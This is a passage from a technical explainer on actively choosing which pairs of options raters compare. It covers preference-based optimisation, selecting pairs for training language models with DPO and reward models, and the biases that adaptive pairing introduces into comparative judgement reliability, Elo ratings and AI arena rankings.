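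Their method chooses each new option by how much the rater's answer is expected to reveal about the highest achievable utility. It also lets the rater say there is no noticeable difference. In simulations where raters would give this answer for 10% to 34% of random pairs, the method had lower average regret than EUBO on all seven test functions. On one of them, Branin, its regret after 30 rounds was 0.020, compared with 0.034 for EUBO. When the software ignored the possibility of an unnoticeable difference, its regret on Branin rose to 0.031. When the simulated raters always had a definite preference, EUBO did better.

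Three machine operators then tried the method with real products, adjusting the temperature, water supply and screw speed. Each completed 30 rounds, the first 15 of which followed a fixed plan. All three were satisfied with the final recommendation. They then tried between one and four times to improve on it by hand, but preferred none of the results. The trial did not compare the method with any other, so it shows that the method is practical but not that it finds better products than an experienced operator would.

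In this design, the new sample also always comes second. If people tend to favour whatever they tasted most recently, every comparison is biased towards the new sample, and the designer can't balance this by changing the order. Erarslan and colleagues' model doesn't include such effects.

### When there are too many settings to search everywhere

With dozens of settings, a local search can be more practical. TuRPBO, the most robust local method that Menn and colleagues tested, searches within a region around the current favourite. The region expands after several challengers in a row beat the favourite and shrinks after several in a row lose. It starts wide, so the search can leave a poor starting point before it settles on one area.

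Another method, PrefSQP, compares the current option with random neighbours to estimate the slope and curvature of the utility function. It then moves in a direction that seems likely to increase utility. On smooth functions, PrefSQP was more likely than TuRPBO to get trapped on a poor peak when the search started from only two options.

qEUBO has a different weakness. In some of Menn and colleagues' tests, the software knew the correct length scale, while in others it had to estimate this from the answers. qEUBO's performance was sensitive to this change. As the dial example shows, a length scale that is too long can make the software dismiss a distant region without testing it.

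Menn and colleagues also used comparisons to train two simulated walking robots, one with 33 adjustable settings and the other with 102. Before each search, they tested random combinations of settings, five for each adjustable setting, and started from the best combination. TuRPBO achieved the best final performance on both robots. Purely local methods were less reliable without these initial tests, so they are most useful for improving an existing system, such as a robot controller.

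These searches are much longer than most people would tolerate. The robot with 102 settings required 510 initial tests and another 1,020 rounds. Menn and colleagues suggest that a global search could find a promising region before a local search refines the result, but they leave testing this to future work.

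## Does active selection help when training language models?

The searches in the previous section end by recommending one option. Training a language model instead aims for good answers to questions that no rater has seen. It starts from thousands of prompts, and language models write several new answers to each one. A judge compares one or a few pairs of answers per prompt, and most answers never appear again. No answer can build up a long record of wins and losses, so a label is useful only if it helps the model answer other prompts.

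The software can choose the prompts as well as the pairs. With 60,000 prompts and 30 answers to each, there are 435 possible pairs per prompt and about 26 million altogether.

Doubts about active selection date back to the start of modern RLHF. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues reported the mixed results with ensemble disagreement that Cercola and colleagues describe. Experiments published in 2026 compare more selection rules and help explain why some fail.

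### How a labelled pair changes the model

Most of these experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on labelled pairs without a separate reward model. DPO makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. It treats the change in an answer's probability as a utility:

u = β × ln(probability now / probability at the start)

The developer sets β. Suppose it is 0.5, and training has made the model twice as likely to write answer A about South Africa's president and half as likely to write answer D. The utility difference is 0.5 × (ln 2 − ln 0.5) ≈ 0.69, so the model's predicted probability that A beats D is 0.67.

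Each label produces a correction proportional to one minus the probability the model gave that label. This factor is 0.33 if the judge prefers A, 0.67 if the judge prefers D, and only 0.05 for a label the model predicted with probability 0.95.

### Pairs with a large gap in quality

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine rules for choosing pairs. The researchers had 30 open models from 12 families answer each prompt. An ensemble of small neural networks predicted each answer's utility and a range of uncertainty around it, and the active rules used these predictions to choose two answers. An AI judge scored both answers for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following, and the one with the higher average became the preferred answer. The researchers retrained the ensemble before choosing the next batch.

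They tested each finished dataset in two ways. First, they trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on it with DPO and measured the model's average score on four benchmarks, which covered mathematics (GSM8K), following instructions (IFEval), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and general quality (AlpacaEval 2). Second, they trained a separate reward model on it and tested that model on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The table shows the gain over the starting model. The researchers treat differences of at least 0.008 in the first column of results and 0.02 in the second as significant.

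| Rule | Pair it chooses | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaQwen | Always a large and a small Qwen 3 model, with the large one assumed better | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| DRTS | The best answer in one random draw of utilities and the worst in another | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest gap that is still plausible | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| MaxMin | The best and worst, after judging all 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
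| Random | Any two | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | The best of four random answers and one of the other three | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| Double Thompson sampling | The best answer in each of two random draws | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain chance of winning | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| MaxMinLCB | The answer with the best worst-case chance and its toughest rival | +0.016 | +0.230 |

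The last three rules come from research on dueling bandits, and all three led to worse language models than random choice. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB also led to worse reward models. These two rules found strong answers but often paired them with each other. In the example about South Africa's president, they would tend to show A with B. That pair can teach a model to recommend checking sources, but not to avoid naming a president who has left office.

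Melikidze and colleagues designed DRTS and DeltaUCB, which would instead tend to show A with D. Language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these methods were better than those trained on 60,000 random pairs. The reduction in pairs was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 to match training on a full dataset without active selection.

MaxMin found the answers that the judge actually scored highest and lowest, yet DRTS trained a better language model, so a larger gap was not always better. Variety seems to matter too. DeltaQwen, which always compares the same two models, trained the best language model but by far the worst reward model. It also did much worse when IPO or SimPO replaced DPO as the training method.

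More than half of DRTS's advantage over random choice in the first test came from AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers. DRTS led by 0.182 there, but by only 0.031 in mathematics and 0.022 in following instructions. Since an AI judge also supplied the training labels, part of the gain may reflect preferences common to AI judges.

The two rules also did well on three other collections, which ranged from 80,000 to 272,000 prompts. On two of these, however, the original labels produced better reward models. Both of those collections contained a dataset curated for training reward models.

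### Pairs that are nearly tied

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for close pairs instead. They want a reward model that correctly predicts which answer people prefer in every pair on a fixed list. For each pair, they calculate a confidence interval for the utility difference. If the whole interval is above or below zero, we can already tell which answer is better, even if the interval is wide. D-optimal design can still select such a pair, because it is meant to reduce uncertainty about the utilities whether or not the winner is clear.

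The simpler method scores a pair by half the width of its interval minus the size of the estimated difference. Suppose the estimate is 2.9 ± 1.5 for A against D and 1.2 ± 1.3 for B against C. The scores are −1.4 and 0.1, so the software asks about B and C. We know the difference between A and D less precisely, but we already know that A is better.

Suppose there are 100 pairs, each depending on a different feature, and the utility difference is 1 for 99 of them and 0.1 for the last. A method that considers only the width of the intervals spreads its questions almost evenly until it has settled the hardest pair, so it needs labels in proportion to 100/0.1² = 10,000. The simpler method stops asking about each easy pair once it is settled, so it needs labels in proportion to 100 + 1/0.1² = 200. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, but they show why the saving grows with the number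 of easy pairs.

Zhao and Jun's second method is guaranteed to predict every pair correctly with any chosen probability below 1, and it needs fewer labels when the list is easier. If no pair is more lopsided than 90 to 10, the term in the guarantee that measures the list's difficulty is at most about 1.4 times the matching term in a lower limit on the labels any method needs. The full guarantee has other terms and constants, so the actual number of labels could be much further from the minimum. The proof also assumes that utility depends linearly on known features and that no pair is exactly tied.

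Zhao and Jun tested the simpler method on Anthropic HH, a dataset of preferences between AI assistants' answers. They used features from a fixed 2-billion-parameter language model and learned only the weights on those features. Over 50 runs, their method predicted unseen preferences more accurately than random choice and four active methods. D-optimal design did well at first but then improved slowly. Always choosing the pair with the smallest estimated difference improved slowly at first but eventually almost caught up.

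Zhao and Jun then used the reward models to choose the best of eight new answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models scored the chosen answers. On average, answers chosen using Zhao and Jun's method scored higher than those chosen using any of the five other methods, although some differences were within the margin of error. Zhao and Jun did not train a language model in either test, and they leave open how a better reward model would affect that training.

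Another experiment shows why choosing the pair with the smallest estimated difference isn't enough. It simulated 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, and the hard pairs all gave information about nearly the same combination of features. Choosing by smallest difference concentrated on the hard pairs and left the other features uncertain. It settled far fewer pairs than any other method tested.

Close pairs therefore need the most labels when we want to predict every pair on a list, because the remaining mistakes are usually on those pairs. Pairs with a large gap in quality suit DPO better, because it often trains on only one label for each pair, with no way to check whether that label is wrong. A single label is wrong 44% of the time if the better answer would win 56% of comparisons, but only 5% of the time if it would win 95%. Answers with a large gap in quality also tend to differ more in their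 features, which makes each label more informative.

### A large-gap rule that failed to beat random choice

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also tested choosing pairs with large predicted gaps but found no consistent benefit. In its experiments, the model being trained writes new answers at every step, an AI judge labels the chosen pairs, and DPO updates the model. The active rule first selects the prompts for which the model's answers are least predictable. From these, it takes the pairs with the largest difference in utility, using the utilities that DPO derives from the model itself.

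The experiments tested four models with up to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. The judges ranged from a small reward model to GPT-5. The main measure was the win rate, or how often the judge preferred a model's answers after DPO to its answers before DPO.

Across the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 and active selection in 10. Many of these differences were small compared with the variation between the three runs of each experiment, but random choice was ahead in all six combinations judged by a GPT-5 model. With GPT-5 itself as the judge, the 7-billion-parameter model showed no improvement from active selection, with a win rate of 49.0%, compared with 54.7% for random pairs.

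A model can also have a high win rate after training has ruined it. In one example with Gemma-2B, an open model from Google, the average reply shrank during training from 206 characters to none. By step 500, all 16 replies in the sample were empty, yet the judge preferred the trained model more than 70% of the time. The researchers therefore also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

On this measure, active selection sometimes helped. Training Gemma-2B for harmlessness with a judge specialised in safety lowered accuracy by 9.6 percentage points on average with random pairs and raised it by 0.1 with active selection. With the weakest judge, accuracy fell by 12.4 points with random pairs and 0.4 with active selection. The results with random pairs varied widely between runs, which suggests that only some of them collapsed.

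This protection did not extend to every task. In the instruction-following task with the weakest judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with active selection but gained 1.1 with random pairs. With a stronger judge, Gemma-2B lost more than nine points on average with either method. Active selection therefore can't replace checking the model's general abilities during training.

### Why two large-gap rules gave different results

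One possible explanation is that the two studies used different predictions. At the start of Oh and colleagues' training, DPO gives every answer a utility of zero, so there are no gaps to choose between. Later, the rule selects pairs the model is already confident about, so the correction is small if the judge agrees. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a separate ensemble predicts the gaps, so the language model may still have a lot to learn from a pair with a large gap. Neither study tested this explanation.

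The studies also differ in how varied their answers were. Melikidze and colleagues drew on 30 models, whereas Oh and colleagues used several answers from one model. This matters because a selection rule can produce pairs with a large gap only if some answers are much better than others. Suppose 30 answers have normally distributed utilities with a standard deviation of 1. On average, two random answers differ by 1.1 (a win probability of 0.76), and the best and worst differ by 4.1 (0.98). If the standard deviation is only 0.2, the average gaps shrink to 0.23 (0.56) and 0.82 (0.69).

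Oh and colleagues offer a related explanation. Modern language models have already learned so much that preference training mainly adjusts their style, and random pairs of their own answers may be enough for this. They warn that much larger models may behave differently. They tested only one active selection rule, so their result isn't evidence against methods that favour near-ties or varied batches.

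If the answers are too similar, another approach is to make the model write more varied ones. According to *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025), training that collects new labels as it goes usually relies on the model's randomness for variety. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) adds a bonus for the kinds of answers about which past labels leave the most uncertainty. Without such a bonus, the model may stop producing a kind of answer before anyone has learned whether it is good. Zhang reports better results than strong existing methods on several benchmarks.

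### When can we trust the uncertainty estimate?

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a fast reward model to judge most pairs. They sent a pair to a slower, better language model when the reward model was uncertain because the pair was unlike its training data, rather than because people's choices are noisy. For the same number of calls to the slower model, this gave more accurate preferences than sending it random pairs, and better results when they used the judgements to train a language model.

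The slower judge can be much more accurate on difficult pairs. On the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was right 78.9% of the time, while a leading reward model was right only 46.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. But using uncertainty to choose which pairs go to the slower judge works only if the reward model's uncertainty shows where it is likely to be wrong. In these tests, the reward model's accuracy fell as its estimated uncertainty rose.

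Comparisons reveal only differences in utility, so disagreement about individual answers can be a poor guide to which pairs to compare. Suppose one reward model gives A and D utilities of 2.94 and 0, while another gives them 12.94 and 10. The models disagree about both answers, but the difference is 2.94 in each case, so they make the same prediction about the pair. Software that measures uncertainty separately for each answer may therefore select a pair whose result both models already predict. Measuring uncertainty about the difference avoids this.

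A language model's agreement with itself can mislead too. In *COACT*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) had a model solve each problem eight times and counted how many attempts reached the same answer. Among the problems with high agreement, they selected those least like problems the model had already solved correctly. For the problems selected from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, the model's own choice of the better answer was wrong 82.6% of the time. Choosing only the problems with the lowest agreement would have missed these mistakes.

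### How much of the gain comes from selection?

CoAct combines active selection with two other techniques. In each of four rounds, GPT-5 checks 300 preference pairs against reference answers. The model being trained labels other pairs itself, choosing the answer it reaches most often. It also writes new problems similar to those it can already solve.

After four rounds, CoAct had raised accuracy on GSM8K by an average of 13.25 percentage points over the untrained models, across two models. For Llama3-8B, CoAct reached 43.6%, compared with 34.6% for random selection. Active selection alone, without the self-labelled pairs and the new problems, reached 36.4%. So only about two of the nine points separating CoAct from random selection came from choosing better pairs.

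| Llama3-8B after four rounds | GSM8K | MATH | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 34.6% | 12.1% | 9.6% |
| CoAct's active selection alone | 36.4% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
| Preference uncertainty and entropy | 39.4% | 13.1% | 14.9% |
| Full CoAct | 43.6% | 14.5% | 16.0% |

The third row shows an earlier active method, which favours pairs whose winner is hard to predict and prompts with unpredictable answers. With the same number of GPT-5 labels, it beat random selection on all three tests. With Qwen3-4B, it beat random selection on two of the three. On WebInstruct, a set of physics problems, the difference was more than eight points.

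These results are better than those Oh and colleagues found, but small differences could be due to chance. With random selection, Llama3-8B's accuracy on WebInstruct was 7.1%, 4.7%, 5.1% and 9.6% in successive rounds. The tasks also differ, since a mathematics problem usually has a correct answer that GPT-5 can check, while the best reply to an ordinary request is partly a matter of taste.

Active selection also has less room to help when a model is already good at the task. Qwen3-4B answered 88.4% of GSM8K problems correctly before training, and the final scores for all five methods were within 1.3 points of each other. For Llama3-8B, which started at 23.5%, the final scores differed by up to nine points.

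The largest saving in labels comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), by a Google DeepMind team. Their method used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the results of conventional RLHF with 200,000. It estimates the reward model's uncertainty and uses that to choose informative comparisons. It also updates both the reward model and the language model as labels arrive, and adds a small positive amount to each training signal, so the tenfold saving comes from the whole method, not active selection alone. The team expects a thousandfold saving with a million labels, but this is an extrapolation.

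### Computing costs and label costs

Active selection can reduce the number of labels needed, but it can take more computing time. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, each cycle of choosing pairs, labelling them and updating the model took 180.9 seconds with active selection and 8.95 seconds with random choice. Active selection took about 20 times as long because it had to generate more answers and score each one.

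In these tests, active selection did not reliably save labels. If it had, whether the saving covered the extra 172 seconds of computing per cycle would depend on the price of a label. Assuming a graphics processor costs $4 an hour, that time costs about 19 cents. Yan and colleagues paid nearly 36 cents for each human judgement, so at that rate, saving one label per cycle would be enough. With an AI judge that costs a tenth of a cent per label, active selection would have to save about 190 labels per cycle.

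In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, DRTS and DeltaUCB need the judge to score only two answers per prompt, but 30 models must write answers first. Melikidze and colleagues say their method mainly saves labelling, not answer generation. They suggest choosing which models to use before any of them answers. Their method is therefore most promising when labels come from experts whose time costs far more than generating the unused answers.

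The three experiments that compared selection rules by training language models, *ActiveUltraFeedback*, CoAct and *Random Is Hard to Beat*, all used labels from AI judges. Human labels cost more, so saving one is worth more, but people find close pairs harder to judge and may tire during a session. A rule that saves five-sixths of the labels with an AI judge may save more or less with human raters.

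## Can choosing pairs adaptively distort the results?

Suppose ten options are equally good, and raters judge each one ten times against outside opponents of the same quality. Each option should win half the time, but some will win more or less often by luck. On average, the highest win rate among the ten is 0.74 and the lowest is 0.26.

An adaptive design, which uses earlier answers to choose later pairs, treats these options differently. If it tests the leader ten more times, the new results average 0.50, and the leader's overall win rate falls to about 0.62. If it drops the last-place option, that option gets no later results to offset its bad luck.

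An option's observed win rate will be too low on average if we stop comparing it after a loss, and too high if we stop after a win. Suppose an option wins each vote with probability 0.5, and we ask for a second vote only if it wins the first. Its observed win rate will be 0 half the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time, which averages 0.375. If we instead ask for a second vote only if it loses the first, the average is 0.625.

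Adaptive designs can distort results by giving options different opponents, biasing the estimated utilities, and making a study look more reliable than it is.

### Win rates depend on the opponents

Suppose raters compare answers A and B about South Africa's president 90 times, C and D 90 times, and B and C 20 times. The Bradley–Terry model predicts these win rates:

| Answer | Utility | Expected win rate |
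|---|---|---|
| A | 2.94 | 0.73 |
| B | 1.94 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| D | 0 | 0.32 |

B is a better answer than C but has a much lower win rate, because it is mostly compared with A. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model corrects this by accounting for the strength of the answers each one is compared with.

*3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where people play two games built by different AI systems and vote for the better one. The paper reports each system's raw win rate and its expected win rate against an average opponent. GPT-6 Astra won 66.2% of its comparisons and GPT-6.1 Sol won 62.8%, but their expected win rates were almost equal, at 69.2% and 69.1%. For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the adjustment widened the gap from about 3 points to 10. The adjusted scores also give more weight to rarely shown pairs, so opponents may not explain the whole difference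 between the raw and adjusted scores.

### Close pairs can stretch the scale

Even the Bradley–Terry estimates can be biased when each option has few comparisons. Hamilton and Tawn (2024) explain in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* that when two strong options of similar quality are compared, one must win, and the model gives it credit for beating a strong opponent. Adaptive designs produce many such pairs. An option that wins 60% of its votes has an estimated utility about 0.41 above its opponents'. If those opponents are ordinary but early luck has raised their estimates to 1, the option's estimate becomes about 1.41.

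Hamilton and Tawn simulated studies with 100 items, each compared 20 times. They tried four standard corrections, which keep estimates finite when an item wins or loses every comparison. With random pairing, all four worked well. With Swiss pairing, the estimates were too high for strong items and too low for weak ones, and only one correction kept the overall spread close to the true value.

The most common correction adds 0.3 × (1 − 2 × win rate) to an item's number of wins. In a Swiss design, a strong item may win only 12 of its 20 comparisons because its opponents are also strong, so the correction removes only 0.06 of a win. The more successful method replaces the observed win rate with the item's estimated chance of beating another item, averaged over all the others. If that average is 0.9, the correction removes 0.24 of a win.

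They then reanalysed judgements of 150 English essays from GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at 16. Tom Bramley and Sylvia Vitello had collected the judgements for a 2019 study, using adaptive pairing with one group of examiners and random pairing with another. Each essay had about 14 judgements under each method. The table shows the standard deviation of the estimated utilities.

| Correction | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All data |
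|---|---|---|---|
| As originally published | 4.65 | 1.77 | 1.52 |
| Common correction, strength 0.3 | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Correction using all opponents, strength 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Correction using all opponents, strength 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

For the same essays, the published spread was more than twice as large with adaptive pairing. The strongest correction removed most of this difference, but it seemed to compress the scale too much when the pairs were random, so no single setting suits every design.

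Hamilton and Tawn therefore propose simulating the whole study repeatedly, starting from the estimated utilities and using the same pairing rule. If an item's estimate is 3.0 and its simulated estimates average 3.4, they assume the original estimate was also 0.4 too high and reduce it to 2.6. With 40 simulations per study, this brought the bias close to zero. But the analyst has to know exactly how the software chose the pairs. Hamilton and Tawn couldn't use the method on the essays because those details weren't available.

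### Does the right analysis make the bias disappear?

Market researchers have debated a similar problem. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, studied software that estimates how much buyers value each feature of a product. The software shows a buyer two versions that it predicts they will like about equally, and asks how strongly they prefer one. Some pairs look balanced only because of errors in earlier answers. Choosing the pair that looks most balanced favours these pairs, so the true difference in preference tends to be larger than the software predicts.

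Hauser and Toubia simulated 1,000 buyers of a laptop bag. The software overestimated the value of every feature, by about 18% for the least important and 12% for the most important. Because it also overestimated the importance of price, it put the value of the most important feature, a protective boot, at $142 instead of the true $150. A company that could add the boot for $145 would wrongly leave it out. When they replaced the random errors with new ones but kept the questions balanced, the bias disappeared.

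Hauser and Toubia also examined data from real buyers, 80 of whom answered adaptive questions and 88 a fixed set. The estimated feature values were 42% larger on average in the adaptive group. A handle, for example, was valued at $28 in that group and $16 in the other, which would matter to a company considering a $20 handle. Chance differences between the groups may explain part of this, and they considered the bias modest overall. They suggest that one way to reduce it is to ask buyers to choose an option instead of rating how strongly they prefer it.

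*Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* argues that we can ignore how the software chose its questions if we base the analysis on the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed answers for each possible set of utilities. The pairing rule doesn't change which utilities make those answers most probable. Hamilton and Tawn agree that the same pairs and answers give the same estimates whether or not the pairs were chosen adaptively. But adaptive designs produce misleading sets of answers more often, so the estimates can still be biased on average.

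The two positions fit together in the earlier example, where we ask for a second vote only after a win. If we start by treating every win rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the Bayesian estimate of the rate is (wins + 1)/(votes + 2). A single loss gives an estimate of 1/3 instead of 0. The average estimate is 0.48, much closer to the true 0.50 than the raw average of 0.375. If real options' win rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, these estimates would be right on average across all options. Being right on average therefore depends on a realistic starting assumption and on keeping all the answers that influenced the choice of pairs. Hauser and Toubia found that pulling individual buyers' estimates towards the average did not remove the bias in their case.

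### High reliability from random answers

Adaptive comparative judgement is a method of marking schoolwork in which examiners compare pieces of work and software pairs those with similar estimated quality. Its usual measure of success is scale separation reliability, the share of the variation in the estimated utilities that reflects real differences:

reliability = 1 − (measurement error / spread of estimates)²

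Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes an early trial with about 350 design portfolios. The spread of the portfolios' scores was 4.45 times the measurement error, giving a reliability of 0.95. If adaptive pairing had doubled the spread without changing the stated error, the true reliability would have been only about 0.80.

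Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce a reliability above 0.8 even when the answers are random. A reliability of 0.8 means the estimates' spread is about 2.2 times their stated error. Random answers reflect no real differences, so all of that spread is error and the true reliability is zero.

Bramley and Vitello's study of GCSE essays tested this with real examiners. Adaptive pairing gave a reported reliability of 0.97. Examiners also compared every possible pair among 20 of the essays, which let the researchers measure how far the scale had stretched. Correcting for the stretching reduced the reliability to 0.84. Random pairing gave 0.72, but its estimates agreed slightly better with other measures of the essays' quality. So adaptive pairing may have improved reliability, but by much less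 than the difference between 0.97 and 0.72.

Kimbell, who worked on the project that developed the method, accepts that the original software inflated reliability under some conditions. The early software aimed for pairs about 0.67 apart in utility. He describes a solution from 2018, in which Camila Rangel-Smith and Declan Lynch recommend a minimum gap of 1.5 to 2.5. They also advise against trusting the reliability figure before 15 rounds with a gap of 1.5, or 12 rounds with a gap of 2.5.

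By the p(1 − p) formula, an answer about a pair 1.5 apart gives about a third less information than one about a pair 0.67 apart, and an answer about a pair 2.5 apart gives about two-thirds less. Kimbell reports that Bramley considered the 1.5 gap sensible and agreed that 15 rounds would remove the inflation. But Bramley asked whether adaptive pairing was still worthwhile, since random pairing avoids the problem, though it needs more rounds. Kimbell proposes adjusting how adaptive the software is instead of switching adaptivity off.

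Stopping rules can also bias the results. RM Compare's *Adaptivity*, a page about the current version of the software, says that organisers can stop a session when it reaches the reliability they want. If they check after every round, a chance rise in measured reliability may end the session too early. *Adaptive Selection Algorithm and Standard Error Termination Rule in Comparative Judgement* (Gürel, Şahin and colleagues, 2025) tests rules that stop when the standard error falls to between 0.30 and 0.40. A stretched scale is less likely to trigger this kind of rule, because a larger spread of scores doesn't help to meet it. But each item needs at least about 25 comparisons to reach 0.40 and 44 to reach 0.30, even if every pair is evenly matched.

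A more direct check is to have two separate panels judge the same work. If each panel's reliability really is 0.95 and they value the same qualities, their results should correlate at about 0.95. Kimbell describes a study of International Baccalaureate essays that reported this reliability, but the correlation between panels was only 0.64. Two studies of mathematics work found higher correlations, 0.86 and 0.87, with a reliability of about 0.9. Low agreement shows that another panel could produce a different ranking, but it doesn't prove that the pairing rule is at fault, since the panels may have valued different things.

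### Elo scores depend on the order of games

Even with the same pairs and answers, a ranking can depend on the order in which the answers arrive. The Elo system updates each player's rating after every game:

new rating = old rating + k × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expected result is the player's chance of winning according to the current ratings, and k sets how far one game can move a rating.

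Suppose two AI models start with equal ratings and k is 32. If the first model wins five games and then loses five, it finishes 50 points behind the second, although each has won half the games. If the order is reversed, it finishes 50 points ahead. Recent games count for more because later updates partly replace earlier ones. This is useful for rating chess players, whose strength changes, but not for comparing fixed versions of AI models. The Bradley–Terry model fits all the results together, so it rates the two models equally in either case.

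Reducing k to 4 shrinks the 50-point difference to about one point, but ratings then take much longer to reflect real differences. Another option is to calculate Elo ratings for many random orders of the games and average them.

Elo can still predict well. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) fitted several rating systems to three-quarters of a set of Chatbot Arena votes and used them to predict the rest. Elo had an F1 score, a measure of prediction accuracy with a maximum of 1, of 0.90, compared with 0.82 for the Bradley–Terry model. On another dataset, in which every model had a similar number of comparisons, both scored 0.87. But the Bradley–Terry ranking was more consistent with the majority votes. On the Arena data, when most voters preferred one model to a second and the second to a third, Bradley–Terry ranked all three in that order 77% of the time, compared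 with 68% for Elo.

### How arenas choose and weight pairs

Public arenas rarely give every pair the same number of votes. Chatbot Arena picks models at random, but new ones join as developers release them. In the data that Daynauth and colleagues used, 57 models had 244,978 comparisons in total, ranging from 954 for one model to 30,416 for another.

*3D GameDev Arena* corrects for uneven sampling with inverse-probability weighting. It weights each vote by one divided by the probability of choosing that type of matchup, then rescales the weights to average 1. It hides which AI system made each game until after the vote, and counts a tie or a "both bad" vote as half a win for each side.

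For example, suppose a model beats a strong rival 40% of the time and a weak one 80% of the time, for an average of 60%. If 90 of its 100 votes are against the strong rival, its raw win rate is only 44%. Votes against the strong rival get a weight of 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 and those against the weak one get 1/0.1 = 10. The votes against each rival then have a total weight of 100, which restores the average of 60%. But half of the result now depends on ten votes, so it is about as precise as a result from 36 equally weighted votes.

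Weighting the comparisons stops the most frequently shown pairs from dominating the estimates when the Bradley–Terry model fits the voters imperfectly. If the model fits exactly, it already accounts for the different opponents, and weighting mainly adds noise. Daynauth and colleagues found that weighting made almost no difference on the Chatbot Arena data.

Weighting also can't remove luck from the votes. In the example with ten identical options, every vote has the same weight, and the leader still has an average win rate of 0.74. If an active rule never shows a pair, that pair has no votes to weight.

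### Keeping some votes for checking

Reserving some questions for random pairs gives every pair a chance to appear. Suppose we have 100 options, choose a random pair for one question in five, and let an active rule choose the rest. Every pair then has at least a 1 in 24,750 chance of being the next question. Inverse-probability weighting would be impractical here, because a vote on a pair the active rule would not have picked would count about 20,000 times as much as a vote on the pair it did pick.

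We can instead fit the model to only the actively chosen pairs and test how well it predicts the answers to the random ones. If 200 of 1,000 questions use random pairs, we can measure an accuracy of about 70% with a standard error of three percentage points. Daynauth and colleagues' test was less independent because the votes they held back came from the same uneven mix of matchups as the rest.

Random pairs give little information about any one option, so a claim about the winner has to be tested separately. For the luckiest of the ten identical options, new votes against the same opponents would average 0.50, not 0.74. But the average of ten new votes has a standard error of 0.16, so it could easily be misleading too. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 100 new votes, as many as the original comparison of all ten options used.
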